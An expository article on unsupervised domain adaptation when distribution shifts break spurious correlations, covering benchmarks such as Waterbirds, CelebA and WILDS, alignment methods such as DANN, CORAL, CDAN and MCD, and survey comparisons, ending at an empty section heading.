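# Unsupervised domain adaptation when a distribution shift breaks spurious correlations

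## What is unsupervised domain adaptation, and when does a shift break a spurious correlation?

Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) is the problem of training a classifier for unlabelled data with the help of labelled data from a different distribution. The labelled data come from the source domain and the unlabelled data from the target domain. The goal is high accuracy on the target domain. The problem arises because labels are expensive. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova et al., 2015) gives two examples: training on computer-generated images, which are abundant and already labelled but look different from photographs, and using labelled film reviews to train a classifier for book reviews. A classifier trained only on the source often does much worse on the target. UDA methods try to recover the lost accuracy by also learning from the unlabelled target inputs.

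How hard this is depends on how the two domains differ. Researchers developed most UDA methods for changes in appearance, such as from photographs to drawings. A different problem arises when the classifier has learned to rely on a feature such as the water behind a waterbird, and that feature is no longer correlated with the label in the target domain.

### The problem in symbols

Write p for the source distribution and q for the target distribution. Both are distributions over pairs (x, y) of an input x, such as an image, and its label y. In the setting that Ganin and colleagues describe, the learner receives a sample of labelled pairs (x, y) from p and a sample of bare inputs x from q. It has to produce a classifier h with a low target error:

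target error of h = probability that h(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from q

The learner never observes a label y from q, so the two domains must share one set of labels, as the lecture notes for MIT's machine-learning course *6.7900 Fall 2024* (2024) point out. Domain generalisation is stricter because the learner has no target data at all.

The baseline for every UDA method is source-only training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary supervised training that minimises the average loss on the source data and ignores the target. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, call it the most naive baseline in the field. It can fail badly on the target. Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017), in *VisDA*, trained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, on rendered images of twelve kinds of object.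 Its accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 99.9% on held-out renderings and 28.1% on real photographs. The same network reached 87.3% when they trained it on labelled photographs, which left a gap of roughly 59 percentage points for an adaptation method to close.

### Signal features, shortcuts and two kinds of shift

Let z be a feature of the input, such as the shape of a bird, the background, or the colour of a digit. A signal feature has the same relation to the label in both domains, so p(y | z) = q(y | z). A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the source, but in the target it predicts the label differently or not at all. Source-only training cannot tell the two apart, because the difference lies in q. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, that a model trained by ERM will favour the shortcut whenever it is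 strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn. They cite pneumonia-detection networks that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals and missed the signs of the disease itself.

A shift between domains can affect a spurious feature z in two ways. It can change how often the feature's values occur, or introduce values that the source never contained. Such a shift is benign if none of the shortcuts the classifier learned become misleading. A shift can also change p(y | z), the probability of each label y given the feature. If the classifier relies on that feature, the shift is correlation-breaking, and the reliance now causes errors.

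*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) makes nearly the same distinction, between "diversity shift" and "correlation shift", and gives a numerical measure for each. Diversity shift requires values that occur in only one of the two domains, as when the source holds photographs and the target holds sketches. A change only in how often shared values occur counts as neither kind, although it is benign in the sense above.

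An invented example shows why judging a shift requires looking at the source as well as the target. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds and half are landbirds in both the source and the target. In the target, 80% of the photographs of each type have a land background and 20% have a water background. The source could be balanced, with each type appearing on water half of the time, or skewed, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

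| | Balanced source | Skewed source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with water | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Waterbirds among photographs with water | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy of guessing the bird from the background | 50% | 95% | 50% |

In both cases, the share of photographs with water backgrounds falls from 50% to 20%, so background counts alone can't distinguish them. The change is harmless when the source is balanced, because the background doesn't predict the label there and the classifier learns no background rule that could fail. When the source is skewed, a rule based on the background is 95% accurate on the source but only 50% accurate on the same target, which is no better than chance. The mix rate, the share of target examples on which the shortcut and the signal indicate different labels, is 50% here.

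Published definitions do not all separate these two cases. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines correlation shift as a change in p(z | y), which in its example of cows on grass and camels in the desert is the frequency of each background within a class. Read literally, this definition also covers the balanced source, because the share of waterbirds on water drops from 50% to 20%, even though no rule based on background gains or loses accuracy. The condition on p(y | z) in *OoD-Bench* avoids this problem.

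### Label shift and covariate shift

Two older categories overlap with this division. The MIT notes define label shift as a change in the class frequencies p(y) that leaves p(x | y), the appearance of each class, unchanged. Suppose waterbirds fall from 50% to 10% of all birds in the skewed source, while 95% of each class still appears on its usual background. The chance that a photograph with water shows a waterbird drops from 95% to about 68%, but guessing from the background is still right 95% of the time. Because p(y | z) can change in this way without making the shortcut less accurate, Ye and colleagues' *OoD-Bench* assumes equal class frequencies before comparing two domains, and suggests reweighting the data where the assumption fails. If the new class frequencies q(y) are known, a simple way to correct for label shift is to multiply each predicted class probability by q(y)/p(y) and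 rescale the results to sum to one.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) that leaves p(y | x) unchanged, where x is the whole input. A correlation-breaking shift can also be a covariate shift. In a clear photograph, the bird determines the label whatever the background, so p(y | x) does not change when birds appear against new backgrounds. This is a covariate shift with respect to the whole image and a correlation-breaking shift with respect to the background. The standard remedy for covariate shift, weighting each source example by q(x)/p(x), works here in principle, but only if the source contains some waterbirds on land to upweight.

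When labels are noisy, a shortcut can carry information about the label that the signal does not, and p(y | x) then changes when the correlation breaks. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) uses coloured digits to show both this case and one where p(y | x) stays fixed. In some of its datasets, p(y | x) varies between environments. It builds another by colouring digits at random and then selecting image–colour pairs at a rate that differs between environments, which keeps p(y | x) fixed. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of additive models, classifies correlation shift as latent shift, in which a hidden variable correlates with both the label and some of the features, rather than as covariate shift. This classification fits noisy labels better than clean ones.

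### Complete and incomplete correlation

A spurious correlation is incomplete if a few source examples break it, such as a handful of waterbirds on land, and complete if none do. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, observe that existing work has largely dealt with incomplete correlations, where a method can give extra weight to the labelled exceptions. Under complete correlation there are no exceptions to weight, and the source labels fit "waterbird" and "water" equally well.

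In practice, there is no sharp line between the two kinds. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) uses versions of a bird dataset in which the correlation between bird type and background varies in strength. At 95%, the training set has 45 landbirds on water and 45 waterbirds on land, out of 910 birds in each class. At 99%, it has nine landbirds on water and eight waterbirds on land, and at 100% it has none of either.

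Ordinary training may make poor use of exceptions to a spurious correlation in the source data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks that classified every training photograph correctly, including all the waterbirds on land. On new photographs from the worst-performing group, accuracy was only 60.0%, so fitting the exceptions in training had evidently not produced a rule that generalized to similar photographs.

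### Datasets with a shortcut

Sagawa and colleagues also supplied worst-group accuracy, the usual measure of how much relying on a shortcut hurts a model. A group is one combination of label and shortcut value, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

They built Waterbirds for this purpose. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection, labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and the rest as landbirds, and pasted each bird onto an ocean or lake, or else onto a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of each class is on its matching background. In the test set each class is split evenly. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The label is hair colour (blond or not) and the shortcut is gender. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the group sizes:

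| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
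| | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

The Waterbirds dataset is a clean example of a shift that breaks a spurious correlation. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training set and 22% of the test set, so there is almost no label shift. But 85% of the training photographs with water show a waterbird, compared with 22% in the test set.

CelebA differs in two respects. First, its correlation is lopsided. Only 2% of the men in the training set are blond, so knowing that someone is a man almost rules out blond hair, but hair color is much less certain for women, 24% of whom are blond. Second, its official test set has nearly the same proportions as its training set, so there is almost no shift between them. Worst-group accuracy, which here is usually the accuracy on 180 portraits of blond men, serves as a substitute for accuracy on a shifted target. Experimenters who want a real target have to assemble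 one. Daniels and colleagues use a version with complete correlation, CelebA-CC, whose source contains only blond women and dark-haired men and whose target also includes some blond men and dark-haired women. Waterbirds-CC is built the same way.

Because the Waterbirds test set is balanced and the training set is not, Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still follows this convention. Under this weighting, a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 points. The average therefore describes performance on the source distribution and is a poor guide to performance on a target where the correlation has broken.

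The source-only baseline's accuracy also varies with how it is trained. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Worst-group accuracy was 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, it was 6.7%, although the average was still 93.8%. A method's reported gain over source-only training can therefore depend heavily on the training settings used for the baseline.

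Colored MNIST is harsher than Waterbirds because colour, the spurious feature, predicts the source labels better than shape does. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made it from the MNIST handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour matches the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of a second and only 10% of the test set. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in all three. Adding more source data of the same sort would therefore not lead ERM to prefer shape. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the bird itself gives the right answer in training, apart from some labelling errors that a corrected version fixes. Source-only training on Colored MNIST reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the test set, well below chance.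 The same training on greyscale images gave 73.0%.

### Datasets where the look changes

The standard benchmarks for benign shift keep the classes and change the style. The digit tasks mainly use MNIST, USPS and SVHN. *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) lists 60,000 training images for MNIST and 7,291 for USPS, both of handwritten digits. SVHN has 73,257 photographs of house numbers. *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2017) describes a fourth set, MNIST-M, which blends MNIST digits with patches of colour photographs. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2017) tests the usual transfers, which run from MNIST to USPS, from USPS to MNIST and from SVHN to MNIST. These tasks are old, and some are easy. In 2017, Peng and colleagues already counted MNIST and USPS among the pairs too similar to drive further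 progress.

*Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced Office-Home, a harder dataset of about 15,500 images of 65 kinds of everyday object. The images fall into four domains: art, clip art, product pictures without a background, and ordinary photographs. Each ordered pair of domains is one task, so there are twelve tasks. VisDA, the dataset behind the AlexNet figures above, is larger. Its source domain has 152,397 rendered images, and it has two target domains, one of 55,388 photographs for tuning and one of 72,372 video frames for testing. All three domains have the same twelve classes.

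A change of style is mostly benign in these datasets. If every source image is clip art, "looks like clip art" is true of all 65 classes, so training doesn't teach the model to associate that style with any particular label. The model could still learn to rely on an object's surroundings, since some objects in a source domain may have typical surroundings that the target lacks. *OoD-Bench* (Ye et al.) accordingly describes Office-Home as dominated by diversity shift, and Colored MNIST and a modified CelebA as dominated by correlation shift. Some recent work covers both kinds of shift. For example, *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), which studies methods that update an already trained model on unlabelled target data, reports average and worst-group accuracy for Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, but only average accuracy for Office-Home and PACS, a similar dataset of photographs,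 art, cartoons and sketches.

### The families of methods

Kim and colleagues describe two representative approaches to UDA, alignment and pseudo-labelling (a form of self-training), and report that spurious correlations cause problems for both. Two smaller families of methods address the broken correlation more directly.

- Alignment methods train a network so that its features follow the same distribution in the source and the target, for example by penalising features from which a second classifier can tell the domains apart.
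- Self-training takes the model's own predictions on target inputs as a training signal, either as hard pseudo-labels or by pushing the predictions towards greater confidence (lower entropy).
- Reweighting for a changed correlation uses the unlabelled target data to estimate how the mix of groups has changed, and adjusts the weight of the source examples to match.
- Ensembles trained to disagree fit several classifiers to the same source labels while driving their predictions apart on target inputs, so that one may follow the bird and another the background, and a few target labels can then decide between them.

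## How well do the methods work when only style or background changes?

Every alignment method trains a network that has two parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and a classifier turns the features into a label. The training loss has two parts as well:

loss = classification loss on labelled source images + λ × difference between source and target features

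The weight λ sets how much matching source and target features counts relative to accuracy on the source. A classifier that is accurate on source features should also be accurate on target features if both follow the same distribution. The methods vary mainly in how they measure the difference between the source and target features.

On Office-Home and VisDA, where image style changes, two well-known alignment methods improve on source-only training by 5 to 21 percentage points, and a 2025 method that adds self-training improves on it by more than 30. Results are much weaker on shifts between hospitals, countries or cameras.

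### Domain-adversarial training

In their domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), Ganin and colleagues measure the difference with a second classifier, the domain discriminator, which predicts from an image's features whether the image came from the source or the target. Suppose the source is clip art and the target is photographs. A feature that responds to thick outlines reveals the domain, so the discriminator makes few errors. Training then changes the feature extractor so that the discriminator makes more errors. This weakens the outline feature and leaves features that both domains share, such as the object's shape.

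With n source images and n′ target images, the loss is

E = (1/n) Σ_source L_y − λ [ (1/n) Σ_source L_d + (1/n′) Σ_target L_d ]

Here L_y is the loss for predicting the class and L_d is the discriminator's loss for predicting the domain. The feature extractor and the label classifier minimise E. The discriminator maximises it, which, because of the minus sign, means making its own loss as small as possible. One training step runs as follows:

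1. The feature extractor computes features for a batch of source and target images.
2. The label classifier predicts the classes of the source images, and the discriminator predicts the domain of every image.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the label classifier to lower L_y and the discriminator to lower L_d.
4. The same update adjusts the feature extractor to lower L_y but to raise L_d.

The last step needs a gradient with the opposite sign from ordinary training. Ganin and colleagues obtain it by placing a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the discriminator. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass, so standard software can train all three parts together.

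The justification comes from a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. Leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow, it has the form

target error ≤ source error + divergence between the domains + β

The divergence measures how well a classifier can tell the domains apart. Ganin and colleagues estimate it as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a trained discriminator, so the estimate is 2 when the discriminator is always right and 0 when it performs at chance. The last term, β, reflects how well any single classifier can do on both domains. DANN lowers the first two terms, but its loss doesn't control β, which depends on target labels that the learner never observes. When only the style changes, it is reasonable to assume that β is small, because a classifier that relies on shape can be accurate on both clip art and photographs.

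Ganin and colleagues illustrate the effect with points in a plane forming two interlocking half-moons, one for each class. The target is the same figure rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network classified all the source points correctly but misclassified some of the rotated ones. DANN, with the same architecture, classified both sets perfectly.

### Matching means and covariances

Other methods replace the discriminator with a fixed formula, which avoids training two parts of a network against each other. Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It passes the features through a function φ and compares the averages:

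MMD² = ‖ average of φ over source − average of φ over target ‖²

If φ left the features as they are, MMD would compare only their means, and it would miss a difference in spread. Long and colleagues choose a φ with so many dimensions that MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. They never have to compute φ itself. A kernel k, a function that scores how similar two sets of features are, gives the same quantity:

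MMD² = average k(source, source) + average k(target, target) − 2 × average k(source, target)

The penalty is large when images resemble others from their own domain more than those from the other domain. Because the result depends on the kernel, the method combines several kernels.

Their network, DAN, starts from a version of AlexNet that had already learned to classify the large ImageNet photo collection. They freeze its first three layers, which compute general-purpose features, and fine-tune the next two. The last three layers are the most specific to the original task, so the penalty applies there:

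loss = (1/n) Σ_source L_y + λ Σ_{ℓ=6..8} MMD²(source features in layer ℓ, target features in layer ℓ)

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares less. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, match only the covariance matrices C_S and C_T, which record how strongly each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. For d features, the penalty is

CORAL loss = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4d²)

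where the double bars stand for the sum of squared differences between the entries. On its own, this loss has a useless solution. A network that maps every image to the same point has a CORAL loss of zero, and no classifier can work with such features. The classification loss on the source rules this out.

The early gains were small. Sun and Saenko tested CORAL on Office-31, which has 31 classes of office objects in three domains: Amazon product pictures, digital SLR photographs and webcam images. Average accuracy over the six transfers was 70.1% without adaptation, 71.3% with DAN and 72.1% with CORAL. The gain was larger when the domains differed more. CORAL raised accuracy from 61.6% to 66.4% on the transfer from Amazon pictures to webcam images, but only from 95.4% to 95.7% on the transfer from SLR to webcam images.

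### Taking the classes into account

DANN, DAN and CORAL compare the source features as a whole with the target features. Their penalties therefore allow a network to match source cups with target bowls, as long as the overall distributions agree. Two methods from 2017 address this problem.

In *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduce CDAN, which keeps DANN's discriminator but gives it every feature multiplied by every predicted class probability. If f is the list of features and the classifier gives 90% to "cup" and 10% to "bowl", the input is the pair (0.9f, 0.1f). A confident prediction of "cup" puts nearly all of f into the cup position, so the discriminator in effect compares source cups with target images that the classifier classifies as cups. If CDAN appended the probabilities to the features instead of multiplying, the average input would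 give the mean features and the mean prediction, but not the mean features of each class.

This input grows quickly, reaching 16,640 entries with 256 features and Office-Home's 65 classes. Above 4,096 entries, Long and colleagues replace it with a smaller random approximation. A more basic problem is that the target predictions may be wrong. One version of CDAN gives more weight to examples with confident predictions, which limits the damage from uncertain predictions but not from confident mistakes.

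Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, do without a domain discriminator. Their method, MCD, puts two label classifiers on top of one feature extractor and starts them from different random weights. For K classes, it measures their disagreement on an image as

d = (1/K) Σ_k | p₁(k) − p₂(k) |

where p₁(k) and p₂(k) are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to class k. With two classes and predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), the disagreement is 0.6. Training repeats three steps:

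1. Train the feature extractor and both classifiers to label the source images correctly.
2. Hold the feature extractor fixed, and train the classifiers to disagree as much as possible on target images while still labelling the source correctly.
3. Hold the classifiers fixed, and train the feature extractor to reduce their disagreement on target images.

Training on the source labels makes the two classifiers agree on source images, so they can disagree only on target images whose features differ from anything in the source. The second step finds those images, and the third moves their features towards regions the source covers. Saito and colleagues report that performance drops significantly if the second step leaves out the source labels.

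Like MCD, ensembles trained to disagree make classifiers give different predictions on target images. MCD then changes the features until the classifiers agree, while the ensembles keep the disagreement.

### Results on stylised and rendered images

*SPA++* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with older ones on the standard benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on Office-Home, VisDA and DomainNet. DomainNet contains about 600,000 images in 345 classes, and the paper tests transfers between its clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches. The network is ResNet-50 for Office-Home and the larger ResNet-101 for the other two.

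| Method | Office-Home | VisDA | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only training | 46.1 | 52.4 | 43.3 |
| DANN (2015) | 57.6 | 57.4 | 47.2 |
| MCD (2017) | – | – | 47.5 |
| CDAN (2017) | 65.8 | 73.7 | 49.1 |
| SPA++ (2025) | 77.2 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

On Office-Home, DANN beat source-only training on all twelve transfers, by 7.6 to 16.9 points. On VisDA, its average gain was only 5 points, and accuracy fell in five of the twelve classes. Accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 51.9% on plants and from 79.7% to 65.1% on motorcycles. CDAN reached 83.4% on plants and 88.1% on motorcycles, and did worse than source-only training only on cars. This pattern is consistent with DANN having matched some target images with the wrong source classes.

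Better networks account for part of the progress. Source-only training reached 28.1% on the VisDA photographs with AlexNet and 52.4% with ResNet-101. The SPA++ figures also depend on techniques other than alignment. The method builds on DANN, represents each domain as a graph that links similar images, and matches the spectra (sets of eigenvalues) of the two graphs. It also assigns pseudo-labels to target images from confident predictions for their neighbours, and trains the network to give consistent predictions for altered copies of the same image. Without this consistency training, accuracy on Office-Home was 75.3%.

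Some changes of style alone remain hard to adapt to. On Office-Home, SPA++ reached 88.6% when adapting from ordinary photographs to product pictures, but only 61.1% to 63.6%, depending on the source, when the target was clip art.

Researchers usually measure accuracy on Office-Home and VisDA using the same target images that the method trained on without labels. The DomainNet figures come from a separate test split. SPA++ improves on source-only training by about 19 points on DomainNet, compared with 31 on Office-Home and 36 on VisDA. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the test split may not explain the smaller gain.

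Adapting a model to a new style does not protect it against other changes to its inputs. In *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) attacked five adapted models, including CDAN, with perturbations chosen to cause errors but too small for people to notice. Target accuracy fell sharply on all four benchmarks, which included Office-Home and VisDA.

### Hospitals, cameras and satellites: WILDS 2.0

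Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, asked whether such gains would carry over to shifts that arise in practice. WILDS is a collection of ten datasets with such shifts. In one of them, a tumour classifier has to work at a new hospital. Version 2.0 added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets, making each of the eight 3 to 13 times larger.

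The study compared source-only training with alignment methods (DANN and CORAL), self-training methods (Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student) and self-supervised pretraining. In self-supervised pretraining, a network first learns from unlabelled data by solving an artificial task, then trains on the source labels. The study used SwAV for images, which learns to assign altered views of an image to the same cluster, and masked language modelling for text, which predicts deleted words.

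For each method, they tried ten random settings per dataset, but for the pretraining methods they tuned only the second stage. They chose the best setting using labelled validation data from domains other than the target, if the dataset had such domains. On the image classification tasks, every method, including source-only training, used the same strong data augmentation, which randomly changed the colour, geometry and visible parts of the training images.

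In the table, higher is better throughout, and a dash means that they did not run the method.

| Dataset and task | Test condition | Measure | Source-only | DANN | CORAL | Best self-training | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumours in tissue | New hospital | Accuracy, % | 82.0 | 68.4 | 77.9 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| FMoW: land use from satellites | Later years | Accuracy in worst region, % | 34.8 | 34.6 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
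| iWildCam: animal species | New cameras | F1 score averaged over species | 32.2 | 31.9 | 27.9 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| PovertyMap: wealth from satellites | New countries | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in fields | New locations and dates | Detection accuracy, % | 50.5 | – | – | 49.3 | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA: molecular activity | New molecular structures | Average precision, % | 28.3 | 20.4 | 26.6 | 27.5 | – |
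| Amazon: star ratings | New reviewers | Accuracy for 10th-percentile reviewer, % | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | 53.9 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Same distribution | Worst-group accuracy, % | 66.6 | – | – | 66.9 | 65.7 |

Neither DANN nor CORAL beat source-only training on any of the six datasets where Sagawa and colleagues tested them. The clear successes were Noisy Student and SwAV on Camelyon17 and FMoW. Pseudo-Label's lead of 0.3 points on CivilComments was far smaller than the variation between training runs.

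Camelyon17 comes closest to a change in style alone, because hospitals stain tissue differently, which changes the colours. Data augmentation raised the accuracy of models trained only on source data from 70.8% to 82.0%. Sagawa and colleagues note that the augmentation's random colour changes imitate the differences in staining. SwAV added another 9.4 points. Part of that gain may reflect initialisation, because the Camelyon17 networks started from random weights, while those for iWildCam and FMoW were pretrained on ImageNet.

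Class frequencies probably explain DANN's poor result on Camelyon17. Half of the labelled patches contain tumour, but Sagawa and colleagues expect only about 5% of the unlabelled ones to. If DANN matched the source and target features perfectly and its classifier made no errors on the source, the classifier would predict "tumour" for half of the unlabelled target patches. It would therefore misclassify at least 47% of the normal patches, which would limit its accuracy on the balanced test set to about 76%. DANN scored 68.4%. Label shift can thus make alignment fail even when the change in appearance is harmless. Results on this dataset also vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for source-only training, so CORAL's smaller deficit could be due to chance.

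On iWildCam, the unlabelled images came from 3,215 additional cameras, none of them target cameras, so the methods could not adapt to the target itself. For iWildCam and FMoW, Sagawa and colleagues also ran source-only training with the true labels of the unlabelled images added. This reached 44.0 on iWildCam and 58.7% on FMoW, compared with 32.2 and 34.8% without the extra labels. The additional images evidently contained useful information that none of the methods extracted.

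### CivilComments is a different problem

CivilComments should be considered separately from the hospital and location shifts. The task is to detect toxic online comments, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions identities such as Muslim, Black or female. If comments that mention a certain identity are more often toxic in the training data, a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. This shortcut leads to errors on harmless comments that mention the identity.

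As in CelebA, the labelled training and test data follow the same distribution. Sagawa and colleagues did not run DANN or CORAL here because they regarded the labelled and unlabelled comments as coming from one distribution too, so alignment would have no difference between distributions to reduce. The source-only model classified 89.8% of comments correctly, but only 66.6% in the worst group.

More labels would not have closed this gap. When Sagawa and colleagues restored the true labels of the 1.55 million additional comments, worst-group accuracy rose by 2.8 points, to 69.4%. Doing the same on FMoW added 24 points. A shortcut could explain the small gain, since more comments from the same source contain the same correlation. But extra labels also helped little on Amazon, so a small gain does not prove that a shortcut is responsible.

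### From sketches to hospitals

Sagawa and colleagues also ran their implementations on a standard style shift, from photographs to sketches in DomainNet. The table shows the change in percentage points relative to source-only training with the same augmentation.

| Method | DomainNet, photographs to sketches | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | +3.5 | −13.6 | −0.2 |
| CORAL | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.7 |
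| Pseudo-Label | +0.2 | −14.3 | −1.1 |
| FixMatch | +14.3 | −11.0 | −2.7 |
| Noisy Student | +3.8 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| SwAV | +2.3 | +9.4 | +1.5 |

FixMatch was by far the best method on sketches but lowered accuracy by 11 points on Camelyon17. Noisy Student, which also trains on pseudo-labels, helped on all three datasets. One difference Sagawa and colleagues point to is that FixMatch generates new pseudo-labels in every batch from the start of training, while Noisy Student first trains a complete model on the source data and updates its pseudo-labels rarely.

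The comparison somewhat favors DomainNet over WILDS. For DomainNet, Sagawa and colleagues followed common practice and used target labels to choose the hyperparameters, though a real application would not have those labels. For WILDS, they chose them using data from a hospital (Camelyon17) or years (FMoW) different from the target's. Some of the advantage on sketches may therefore come from better tuning.

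The WILDS results are also from 2021 and cover only two early alignment methods. Sagawa and colleagues say that newer methods such as CDAN and MCD can perform better. The large gains that Xiao and colleagues reported in 2025 suggest the same, but they were measured on pictures of everyday objects, as in the older benchmarks. High accuracy on Office-Home or VisDA is good evidence that a method can handle a new style of object picture, but little evidence that it can handle a new hospital or country, where class frequencies may change along with the look of the images.

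## What do surveys of domain adaptation cover?

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) sorts methods by how they work and sets out what several of them assume about the shift. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Wilson and Cook, 2018) concentrates on neural networks. Other surveys cover shortcuts. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the 2024 survey that supplied the chest X-ray example above, covers them at length but has almost nothing on unlabelled target data.

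| | Kouw and Loog | Wilson and Cook | *The Clever Hans Mirage* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | One source, one target, no target labels | The same, with deep networks | Models that rely on spurious features |
| Groups of methods | Sample-based, feature-based, inference-based | Alignment, mapping between domains, separate normalisation statistics, ensembles, target-discriminative training | Data-centric, representation learning, post-hoc, specialised |
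| Assumption about the shift | Varies by method; weighting needs covariate or label shift | The inputs change and the task stays the same | The link between label and spurious attribute may fail at test time |
| Data | Heart patients at two hospitals as a running example; no benchmark table | Examples include handwritten digits and house numbers, synthetic and real street scenes | More than 40 datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA, Colored MNIST, Office-Home and PACS |
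| Broken correlations | No separate treatment, but related warnings under other names | The definition allows them without separating them from changes of style | Main subject |
| Unlabelled target data | Central | Central | One clause, on label shift at test time |

### Kouw and Loog on the kinds of shift

The running example in Kouw and Loog is predicting heart disease from age and cholesterol, with a source hospital in Budapest and a target hospital in Long Beach, California. The Californian patients are older on average. Sample-based methods give more weight to the Hungarian patients who resemble the Californian ones. Feature-based methods transform the data, for example by shifting the Hungarian patients' ages upwards before training. Inference-based methods build the adaptation into fitting the classifier, for instance by minimising its error under the least favourable labels the target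 patients could have. DANN is a feature-based method, and self-training is an inference-based one.

The ideal weight for a source example is q(x, y)/p(x, y), but computing it requires target labels. Kouw and Loog therefore consider only covariate shift and label shift, where the weight reduces to q(x)/p(x) and q(y)/p(y) respectively. They exclude a third kind, called concept shift or conditional shift, because handling it requires labels from both domains.

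A broken correlation may or may not be a covariate shift. It is one when the labels are clean, as in Waterbirds, but when they are noisy, as in Colored MNIST, p(y | x) changes and the review's weighting methods do not apply. Someone who knows only that a shortcut has stopped working cannot tell which case they have.

Even where weighting applies, it can be inefficient. Kouw and Loog note that the weights tend to vary smoothly around one when adaptation succeeds, while in one kind of failure a few examples get large weights and the rest get almost none. Waterbirds comes close to the second pattern. Reweighting its training set to match the group proportions of the test set gives a weight of about 10 to the 240 birds on the "wrong" background and about 0.5 to the other 4,555. The 4,795 weighted images then have an effective sample size of about 910, by the usual formula (Σw)²/Σw². This calculation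 assumes that the right weights are known, but the learner would have to estimate them from images, and Kouw and Loog warn that it is difficult to measure how well two distributions match in high dimensions.

### A test that can mistake a broken correlation for label shift

Assumptions such as covariate shift cannot be checked without target labels, and Kouw and Loog conclude that nobody can predict how well a method will do on a given dataset. They write that every adaptive classifier fails dramatically in some case. They regard statistical tests as crucial and list several, including one for label shift that compares the class proportions in the source with those a classifier predicts on the target.

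The label-shift test assumes that each class looks the same in both domains, and a broken correlation violates that assumption. In the invented bird example with the skewed source, a classifier that uses only the background predicts "waterbird" for 50% of the source photographs and 20% of the target photographs. The test would indicate that waterbirds are rarer in the target, although they make up half the birds in both domains.

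Black Box Shift Estimation, one of the corrections that Kouw and Loog describe, would then make the wrong adjustment. It uses the classifier's error rates on the source to work out what share r of waterbirds would explain the target predictions:

0.95 r + 0.05 (1 − r) = 0.20

The solution is r ≈ 17%. Retraining with the resulting class weights would cut each waterbird's weight to a third and raise each landbird's by two thirds. The method cannot detect the mistake, because a real drop in waterbirds to 17% would produce the same predictions.

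### What the review covers under other names

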